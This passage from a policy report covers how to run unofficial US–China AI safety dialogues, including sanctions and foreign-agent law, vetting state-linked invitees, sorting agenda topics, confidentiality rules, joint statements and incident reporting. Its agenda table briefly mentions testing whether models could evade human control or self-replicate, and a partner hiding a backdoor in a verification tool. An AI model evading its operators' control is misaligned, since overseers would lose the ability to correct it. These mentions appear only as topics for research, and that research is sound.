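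Iran falls under broader sanctions. Treasury regulations allow most residents of Iran, but not Iranian government officials, to take part in public conferences, and a closed workshop is unlikely to count as one. An American organizer would need legal advice before inviting a researcher from the Iranian foreign ministry's institute.

### The NeurIPS dispute

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, misread these lists in 2026. The handbook for its main track, published on 23 March, linked to a Treasury search tool that covers more restrictions than the conference has to follow, as The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reported. The tool includes a list of Chinese companies whose shares Americans may not buy, among them Huawei and SenseTime. That restriction does not stop a conference from reviewing papers by those companies' researchers.

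The China Association for Science and Technology announced that it would stop accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. Baptista reported for Reuters that it would instead pay for domestic conferences, or for international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese academics". NeurIPS soon corrected its policy and apologized, blaming a miscommunication with its lawyers. It said it had never intended to restrict participation beyond its legal obligations (NeurIPS, 2026).

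The people most at risk were Chinese researchers who had done nothing wrong and were exposed only because of their employer. Their own science association responded by withdrawing their travel funding. The mistake also gave officials in Beijing an argument for keeping scientists at home.

The corrected rule still goes beyond individuals. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* bars submissions from SDNs and from anyone the conference reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. A doctoral student at a blocked university cannot submit a paper unless the university comes off the list or the student leaves. The notice also places the sanctions office in the State Department, though it belongs to the Treasury. A small organizer without a legal team could easily make worse mistakes, and should get written advice on each doubtful name before sending invitations, because delaying an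 invitation does much less damage than withdrawing one.

### Foreign agent laws

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people to register if they do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a government, a party or a company. Acting at a foreign principal's "request" can be enough to count as working for it. The Act exempts people who engage only in genuine academic or scientific pursuits (U.S. Code, *Exemptions*), but the regulations withdraw this exemption from anyone who engages in political activities for the foreign principal (FindLaw, *Exemptions under sections 3(d) and (e) of the Act*).

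A Chinese professor who comes to California to discuss how to test models is probably safe, but the academic exemption will not protect him if a ministry has sent him to persuade Congress to relax chip controls. An American host that publishes an article on export policy at its foreign partner's request may also have become an agent, even if it agrees with every word.

A separate criminal law, Section 951, covers people who act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without first notifying the attorney general. The law firm Wiley notes in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) that these cases generally involve espionage-like behaviour, information gathering or technology purchases.

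Enforcement has changed with the administration. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi issued a directive that observers read as cutting back criminal cases under the Act. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) found that most public enforcement that year continued matters from before the administration took office. But President Trump has also told agencies to investigate non-governmental organizations over violations of the Act, and in September 2026 the Justice Department publicly reminded people of the penalties. The department announced in August 2026 that it would finish revising the regulations, but gave no date. According to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026), it expects to widen exemptions that companies and law firms commonly use, which may not help scholars.

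The government has used the Act against peace activists before. In 1951 it indicted the Peace Information Center, which campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons, and five of its officers, including its chairman, the writer W. E. B. Du Bois, according to FARA.us. The judge acquitted them for lack of evidence that they had acted for a foreign principal, but by then the center had closed.

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme began on 1 July 2025. Under its basic tier, a person whom any foreign government directs to influence British politics, for example by lobbying a minister, must register within 28 days of agreeing to do so. The enhanced tier covered Russia and Iran at launch, but not China. It applies to almost any activity in Britain directed by a covered state, and requires registration within ten days and before the activity starts. The maximum prison terms are two years under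 the basic tier and five under the enhanced one.

Foreign money alone does not trigger the British scheme, because a foreign state must also direct the activity. A Russian scholar would probably not have to register if the foreign ministry only permitted a trip to a London dialogue, but would have to if the ministry instructed the scholar to go. The scheme exempts foreign officials who act openly in their official capacity. An official who attends "in a personal capacity" while following directives could lose that exemption, so Track 1.5 organizers in Britain should settle this with the guest before travel.

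### Four invented invitees

The table applies the four policies to invented people whom a real organizer might plausibly consider.

| Invitee | Exclude | Admit on disclosure | Admit to some sessions | Seek out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese professor who advises a ministry | Loses a scientist and a route to the ministry | Works well, since the role is public | Little reason to | Yes, if the ministry deals with AI |
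| Researcher at a Chinese think tank tied to an intelligence service | Removes a likely collector and a possible messenger | Works if the organizers name the parent body | Policy sessions, but none on security flaws | Only to get a message through |
| Engineer from a Chinese company under US restrictions | Legally necessary for an American host if the company is an SDN | Enough for a company on the Entity List, with published material only | No sessions on unpublished tests | Yes, for knowledge of testing and incidents |
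| Former Pentagon official at an American AI company | Loses access and knowledge of the industry | Must cover contracts, shares and clearances | None where the company stands to gain | Yes, ideally with a technical colleague |

Inviting the professor should be the easiest decision. Her university's website lists her advisory post, so the other participants can take it into account. Some of what she says will reflect the ministry's position, but she can also tell the ministry which of its assumptions foreign scientists doubt. Yoshua Bengio holds a comparable position, and organizers would still invite him.

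Whether to invite the think-tank researcher depends on the meeting's purpose. If the organizers want Beijing to understand that a certain kind of cyberattack could look like an act of war, they have a reason to invite her. She should not attend a session where engineers describe how they broke a model's safeguards. The organizers should tell all participants what specialists say about her institute, and let her know they are doing so. They should refuse her if she applies as a university lecturer and leaves out the institute, just as they should refuse an American who conceals work for the CIA.

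Whether organizers can invite the engineer depends on which list his company is on, and they often confuse the lists. The Commerce Department put the AI company Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), ten months after its head had signed the Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. A Zhipu engineer could still attend a dialogue if nobody gives him controlled technology. If the Treasury had frozen the company's assets, an American organizer would need a licence, and even a Swiss or Singaporean host would have to keep its American partners from providing services to him. China also has restrictive lists, which include American defence companies, so a host in Beijing may have the same trouble with an American guest.

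Like Jack Shanahan, the former Pentagon official no longer works for the government. But he may have kept his clearance, his company may sell to the armed forces, and he may have talked to old colleagues the week before the meeting. He also has a commercial interest, because a company that sells closed models stands to benefit if the meeting proposes delaying the release of powerful open-weight ones. He should disclose all this and let others draft that proposal.

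American organizers tend to regard a move from the Pentagon to an American AI company as a qualification. They would probably be more wary of a retired Chinese officer who had joined a Chinese AI company, though his ties would be much the same. Both can explain how their armed forces think about AI, and both belong in the meeting on the same terms. Under American export law, the former Pentagon official is the riskier guest because he knows unpublished American technology and could disclose it in conversation.

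## How to run a meeting with state-linked participants

After choosing the participants, organizers have to decide who pays, where people meet, what they may discuss and what outsiders may learn. Each decision can reduce a harm, such as a leak or a one-sided joint statement, but usually with some loss of candour or access.

On 31 October 2023, Guest and colleagues published an early guide to AI safety dialogues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They took some of their advice from past meetings, mainly the Pugwash conferences and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for work on recombinant DNA. They also used two Track II handbooks, both mostly about violent conflicts. The rest came from their own knowledge of the field, and they acknowledged that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues. Most advice on running such meetings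 is therefore practitioners' judgement. The better evidence comes from the Cold War and the US–China nuclear dialogue, but it consists of single cases with nothing to compare them to.

### Money and place

A sponsor associated with one bloc gives the other a reason to dismiss the meeting, as Cyrus Eaton's money did for Pugwash's critics in Washington. But the Pentagon funded the unofficial nuclear dialogue with China for fifteen years. A partisan sponsor probably does less damage when everyone knows about it, so organizers should publish the source of every payment, including those for flights and hotels. Each side can also pay its own way. If organizers accept only neutral money, they may have to turn down the only interested funder.

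Guest and colleagues suggest meeting on neutral ground such as Singapore or Switzerland, which both have fairly good relations with Washington and Beijing. They reason that guests speak more freely where neither side seems to be in charge, a view based on the experience of one veteran organizer, Peter Jones. They also recommend checking visa rules, which kept some people away from Pugwash. The drawback of neutral ground is less access to senior officials. IDAIS participants met senior Chinese officials when they gathered in Beijing and Shanghai, but few ministers will travel abroad to meet academics. A series could hold its technical sessions on neutral ground and visit each capital once a year.

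Guests from other countries can make a meeting look less like a contest between two powers. But of the ten countries that had produced the most AI research by 2022, India was the only one besides the United States and China that was not a clear American ally. Beijing may see a panel of eminent scientists from Canada, Britain and France as a larger American delegation.

### Briefing participants on what others may report

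In spring 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, hosted a Track II meeting in Singapore. A representative of a Chinese think tank there pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos, the company's unreleased model, according to telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarizes a New York Times report. The company refused. White House officials were alarmed when they heard about the exchange, and US officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. That was an inference, and a think tank worried about Chinese banks could have asked on its own initiative.

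A briefing before the meeting would not have prevented the request, but it would have told both sides how to handle it. Everyone should get the same page of advice, in their own language, covering at least these points:

- Any participant may report to a government, an employer or a security service, and may include who said what.
- Some participants may have directives that they are not free to mention.
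- The organizers will brief certain officials before and after the meeting, and name them here.
- Anyone who wants a model, code or data should ask the owner in writing. Anyone who receives such a request in the corridor should tell the organizers.

Briefing all participants reduces the risk that people disclose or promise something because they have misjudged the occasion. It also protects guests from authoritarian states, who may not realize that an American they talk to over dinner will report the conversation to old colleagues at the Pentagon. It does make discussion somewhat less spontaneous. Briefing only the Westerners about spies would be worse than no briefing, since the Chinese guests would soon hear of it. Founders Pledge also recommends briefings, but the advice rests on common sense, because nobody seems to have measured whether briefed participants give less away.

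### Sorting the agenda

The same institute followed its guide with *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), which lists subjects that rivals can discuss without leaking sensitive information. Guest and Williams were concerned about two kinds of leak. In "proliferation", a rival learns how to build AI systems that are better at attack or that have both civilian and military uses. In "unintended capabilities disclosure", a rival learns how good a country's systems are, against its government's wishes.

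Participants can disclose information by accident. If an engineer mentions that her company has begun testing its models for skill with pathogens, listeners may conclude that its newest model has that skill. The table groups the topics on the list and adds the related subjects that Guest and Williams consider riskier.

| Theme | Lower-risk subjects | Riskier neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for developers and countries | Lessons from outside audits, from regulation and from red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | Which dangers a developer has just started testing for |
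| International measures | Red lines; new institutions; keeping dangerous models from third countries | How developers protect their model weights |
| How disasters could happen | Published research and possible accidents | Faults seen in unreleased models |
| Technical safety | Failures when AI systems interact; making models averse to gaining power; spotting abnormal behaviour | Better ways to train on human feedback, which also make models more useful |
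| Testing | Auditors' access; tests of whether a model could evade human control | Tests of a model's skill at weapons or cyberattacks |

The distinction in the last row depends on how testers work. To find out how dangerous a model could be, they try to bring out its full ability, for example with clever prompts or extra training. Explaining how to do this for cyberattacks also explains how to get a better cyberweapon. A rival has much less use for a model that escapes its own operators. Still, Guest and Williams concede that methods for testing whether a model can act and copy itself on its own might help someone build more capable agents.

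Newer work adds the danger of sabotage. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked whether joint research in each of four areas would speed up AI generally, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets or give a malicious partner an opening. They judged cooperation on protocols and verification research easier than cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification here means confirming a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power went into training a model, so a rival need not learn anything new from it. But a partner could hide a backdoor in a verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. To address this, they propose developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

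They rated evaluations as harder partly because a simple instruction to "think step by step" had greatly improved models' performance on many tasks. Such an instruction is as useful for selling a model as for measuring one. The ratings are based on expert reasoning rather than measurement, and two of the writers work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. Organizers should avoid overdoing the precautions because, as Guest and colleagues note, a researcher who wants to spread an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference.

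The 2023 guidance advised against dwelling on military uses of AI such as cyberattacks, because national security makes people think in terms of winners and losers. Practice has since moved away from this advice. By 2026 cyberattacks were on the agenda of the London session of IDAIS, and MacCarthy and Schonander listed them first among topics for official talks. The concern is still partly valid, but organizers can address it by limiting discussion to defence and to attacks by criminals and terrorists.

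Even then, organizers need to sort out which kinds of information participants can share. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response* describes how members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Rivals could safely tell each other about threats, such as signs that a gang is trying to steal models, but an unpublished weakness should go privately to the developer who can fix it.

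MacCarthy and Schonander would also exclude export controls, pressure on China to restrict its open models, and Chinese access to American ones. They borrow Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each side explains what it does about a danger and neither makes its safety measures conditional on the other's. This also suits unofficial talks because nobody has to bargain on behalf of a government.

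### When the Chatham House Rule helps

Under the Chatham House Rule, a scientist can say her government's policy is mistaken without being quoted by name in the press. The rule also helps officials judge a proposal on its merits, since those in Washington might reject an idea if they knew it came from Beijing. Pugwash's organizers considered confidentiality essential.

But the rule gives little protection against governments. A participant can break it by naming speakers in a report to a ministry, and nobody outside the ministry is likely to find out. Organizers cannot remove the risk to an Iranian or Chinese scientist who relies on the rule to criticize officials in their own country, and they should say so in the briefing.

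The rule against naming speakers hides influence from people who have to judge an idea but were not in the room. If a ministry's adviser or a Pentagon contractor suggests a passage, and readers see only that "participants agreed", they cannot discount it because of its source. The Asilomar conference invited journalists, and Paul Berg, its main organizer, thought this had kept its recommendations from looking like the work of a secretive club. Guest and colleagues suspect that confidentiality usually matters more for AI dialogues, though they are less sure about keeping the participant list secret.

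Organizers can protect what people say and still publish nearly everything else. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is a background paper that participants in another AI dialogue received before they met in July under the Chatham House Rule. Its publication lets outsiders see where the discussion started. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *Forum on Asia Pacific-Security's Track II Dialogues* (2026), a recap of talks among Americans, Chinese, Japanese and South Koreans, describes the participants as "prominent former officials, experts, and scholars". A count would be more informative, such as seven of twenty participants who advised a government or worked for a body under a ministry. A count could identify people in a small delegation, so organizers may have to combine all countries into one figure.

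Participants can also speak for themselves. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall wrote under their own names about their unofficial discussions in Shanghai and Beijing, which covered testing frameworks, among other topics. A note under the article discloses that Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff, so Chinese readers can judge his background.

### Mixed working groups

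Prepared points suit a plenary session, where delegates know the subjects in advance and the head of their delegation is listening. A group of five working on a concrete problem soon reaches questions that nobody prepared for. Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogue spoke more freely in small groups and exercises. That account comes from the American organizers, but it is some of the best evidence for any of the advice on running meetings.

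Grouping people by profession helps. Guest and colleagues cite Jones's suggestion that Indian and Pakistani submariners might get past a deadlock because they know the same work. For AI, one group might be American and Chinese engineers who respond to security incidents, and another might be people who write regulations.

In 2024 and 2025, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation body in Geneva, ran four meetings in which Chinese and European experts used scenarios. In one scenario, an AI system that advises naval commanders misidentifies a civilian ship. According to the Tsinghua center's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), one of the main concerns was that agencies and countries had no standard way to communicate about such an incident, a concern participants can raise without contradicting any government.

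Facilitators matter in small groups. Jones once ran talks in which each side thought its own politics were messy and the other's orderly, so each was waiting for the other to move first. He pointed this out and the deadlock broke. Language also causes misunderstandings. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so one person may be talking about faulty models while another is talking about hackers or social order. Participants can prevent some of this confusion by writing a shared glossary before the first session.

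Small groups have drawbacks too. They need more interpreters, and a colleague who reports to a security service inhibits people more at a table of five than in a hall of fifty. Organizers can put people from the same institution in separate groups, but it is worth noting if a delegation insists that its members stay together.

### A record of claims

A note-taker can list the factual claims that participants are likely to repeat at home and a way to check each one, without saying who made the claims. The organizers then add the results of the checks and send the list to everyone. The entries below are invented.

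| Claim | Way to check it | Result after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Our open-weight model refuses to write ransomware | Download it and run a published set of requests | Two laboratories tried 200 requests; it complied with 31 |
| Our law makes developers report serious incidents | Read the law in the original language | True, but only for the largest developers |
| Last month's outage was an accident | Compare the operator's logs with a customer's | The operator declined to share its logs |
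| The army will not use this model to choose targets | None open to outsiders | Unchecked |

The record of claims is meant to keep a reassuring remark from being reported as fact in a memo, as the story about infected meat was in Lederberg's. A colleague noticed a contradiction in that story only the next day. However, people may say less if any sentence could end up on the list. Reading the list aloud at the end, and letting speakers correct or withdraw their claims, should help. The case for keeping such a record rests mainly on the one Lederberg episode, and on the general point that a claim is worth more when others can test it.

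### A joint statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks

Suppose a group of American, Chinese and European experts wants to publish a statement on cyberattacks that use AI, and one participant proposes this invented line:

> To defend themselves against AI-enabled cyberattacks, all countries should have equal access to advanced AI models and computing power.

A defender who cannot use the strongest models may miss flaws that an attacker will find. Anthropic gave about 150 organizations in 15 countries access to Mythos for defence, and none of them was Chinese. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing champions open AI in public but privately fears this closed American model.

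The line also serves a wider aim. China's foreign ministry says that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", a phrase Guest and Williams quote from its 2023 initiative on AI governance, and Beijing makes similar arguments against American chip controls. A signed statement would let officials say that leading Western scientists agree. The participant who proposed the line may sincerely believe it and be acting without directives.

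An American could propose a mirror image:

> To prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks, developers should not publish the weights of advanced models.

There is a real argument for this line too, since nobody can recall a published model. But it would put nearly all the burden on Chinese developers, who mostly publish their weights, and would suit American companies that sell closed models. For either line, organizers can ask who would have to change their behaviour if everyone obeyed it. If the burden falls mostly on one side, the line isn't necessarily wrong, but signatories should hear the case against it before they sign, and the text should state whom it affects.

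Stock phrases from government documents are easy to miss in a draft statement. A scientist might add "within the United Nations framework" to sound inclusive. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes an official Chinese text that uses the same words about a future international institution for AI, while Trump opposes global AI rules. Someone who knows the Chinese and US governments' documents should mark every phrase in the draft that matches one, so that signatories know where the wording appears.

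A rewrite could commit both sides to something that outsiders can check:

> Each signatory institution will name a contact point by 31 March 2027. If it confirms that someone has used its AI models or its networks in an attack on a hospital, power grid or other essential service, it will notify the other signatories within 72 hours. Every six months it will publish how many notices it sent to and received from each signatory.

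The commitment must come from institutions because individual experts can't bind a government, or even their employers. Someone with authority would have to sign for each developer or university, while the other participants could endorse the text as individuals.

Both sides already have incident reporting in their own rules. New York's law gives developers about 72 hours to report, California's covers "critical safety incidents", and Chinese frameworks also require rapid reporting of serious incidents, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. China's 2025 action plan also supports a global framework for "threat information sharing", according to *World AI Conference Recap*. A notice would describe what happened and to whom but omit any unpublished software flaw, because Chinese rules forbid sharing such flaws with foreign organizations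 other than the product's maker, and American export law might apply as well.

Organizers can check the published numbers against each other. If a Chinese developer says it sent four notices to an American one, and the American one says it received three, at least one of them is mistaken or lying. But if an institution concealed every incident, both counts would be zero and would match, so organizers should also compare the numbers with attacks that victims and security companies make public.

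Participants could leave the larger questions to governments. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose an official body modelled on existing talks between the U.S. and Chinese militaries about encounters at sea. It would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A request that both governments agree on a definition of an AI incident would suit the statement well, because it favours neither.

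### Dissent and affiliations

In the 1960s the physicist Alvin Weinberg complained that the Russians at one Pugwash conference had insisted on their own wording. A written procedure makes this harder for any delegation. One version could work like this:

1. Two weeks before the meeting, the organizers circulate a draft in every language of the statement. Participants can see who proposed each paragraph.
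2. Participants accept, reject or amend each paragraph in a private note to the organizers.
3. A paragraph stays only if most participants from each bloc accept it.
4. Anyone may decline to sign without giving a reason, or add up to 100 words of dissent, with or without a name.
5. After the last session the text is final. If someone asks for a later change, everyone sees the request, the reason and who made it, and approves the text again.
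6. The published version says how many people took part and how many signed.

Private notes protect a participant who disagrees with the head of the delegation. The fifth step would expose the most suspicious kind of edit, one made after a delegate has consulted officials at home. The published text will look more divided than a unanimous one, and probably blander, because each bloc can veto a paragraph. Bilingual readers should also compare the versions, since the English and Chinese texts of the London IDAIS statement differed slightly.

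Many statements list participants' job titles with a note that they are for identification only. A fairer entry names the participant's employer, the body that oversees it, any post advising a government, and any funder with an interest in the subject. This is easy for the Tsinghua centre, which openly says it does research for China's foreign, science and finance ministries. An entry might read "Tsinghua University; her centre does commissioned research for Chinese ministries", beside "RAND, which runs research centres for the US government". The same form would have filled the blanks beside Fu Ying and Dan Baer on the IDAIS website. Organizers can leave out people who would be in danger if named, and state how many they left out.

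No one has tested this procedure as a whole. The case for disclosing participants' state ties is stronger than the case for any particular voting rule, because concealment did much of the damage to the Iran Experts Initiative and to Sue Mi Terry.

### After the meeting

Organizers who brief only their own government confirm the other side's suspicions. They can instead send the same written summary to officials in every participating country, with copies to the participants. Participants will still report privately, but officials will be able to compare those reports with the summary.

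Organizers will need to send the meeting summary to many recipients. Neither Washington nor Beijing has a body that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security, industry and diplomacy, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A summary sent only to the American Treasury or the Chinese foreign ministry may never reach anyone who can judge its technical content. The summary can also include views that official talks miss. Edelman told Brookings that when diplomats say "intergovernmental", they generally mean that companies and civil society are not invited.

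The Center for International Security and Strategy reports a proposal to invite defence and foreign policy officials to observe the China–Europe meetings. Policymakers would then hear the discussion more directly, and some of the reporting to governments would happen openly. But the meetings would change from Track II to Track 1.5, and speakers would probably go back to their prepared points. To limit this, officials could attend only the closing session.

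Participants also need a debriefing, which Guest and Williams suggest might help them notice an exaggerated impression of the other side's AI. Someone who has heard a rival hint at a secret project can ask colleagues whether the hint is plausible before reporting it to a ministry, where officials tend to assume the worst.

A year later, organizers should check whether participants' institutions have acted, and compare them with similar institutions that stayed away. In a hypothetical case, six of twelve developers that attended have since published safety tests, but so have four of twelve similar developers that did not attend. The meeting then accounts for at most two of the six, and perhaps none, since the developers that accepted the invitation may have cared more about safety to begin with.

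### Changing or closing a channel

Organizers can find some warning signs in their own records. Information may flow in one direction for several sessions, as it did on missile defence in the nuclear dialogue. Some claims may never be open to outside checking, and delegations may shrink or lose their experts. A government may also cite the unofficial talks as a reason to avoid official ones, as the Chinese side did in the nuclear case.

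Silence in a crisis matters more when the channel exists to handle crises. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by staff of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after two aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left a military telephone link unused during the 2023 dispute over its balloon, and calls on that link require 48 hours' notice. The institutions in the invented cyber statement could send each other an unannounced test message every few months. If two in a row get no answer, the contact point isn't working.

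A single refusal to meet is weak evidence that Beijing's approach has changed. In July 2026, Chinese technology companies would not meet a visiting group of advisers to the US Congress (Razdan 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). Observers took this as a sign of a new approach in Beijing, but two months later Chinese officials held talks on AI with US officials.

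Most of these problems call for changing a series rather than closing it. If the talk is one-sided, organizers can require both sides to present on each subject. They can replace an institute that sends only listeners, or move a politicized series to another country. Suspending a series at once is justified only if a government punishes a participant for what he or she said there, or if a host knowingly hid who was running or paying for the meeting. Continuing after either would expose the remaining guests to a danger they had not agreed to.

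Singer (2026), who convenes talks between American and Chinese AI experts, writes that there will never be a good time for AI diplomacy between the two countries. That is a good argument against cancelling a meeting whenever relations worsen, but organizers are poorly placed to judge when their own series has stopped being useful. They can set an end date at the start, perhaps after three years, and ask someone with no stake in the series whether it should continue. If they close it, they should publish the reason and keep the contact list in case talks resume. Dorothy Hodgkin kept writing to Zhou Peiyuan through most of China's 25-year absence from Pugwash, and he led the Chinese delegation when it returned.
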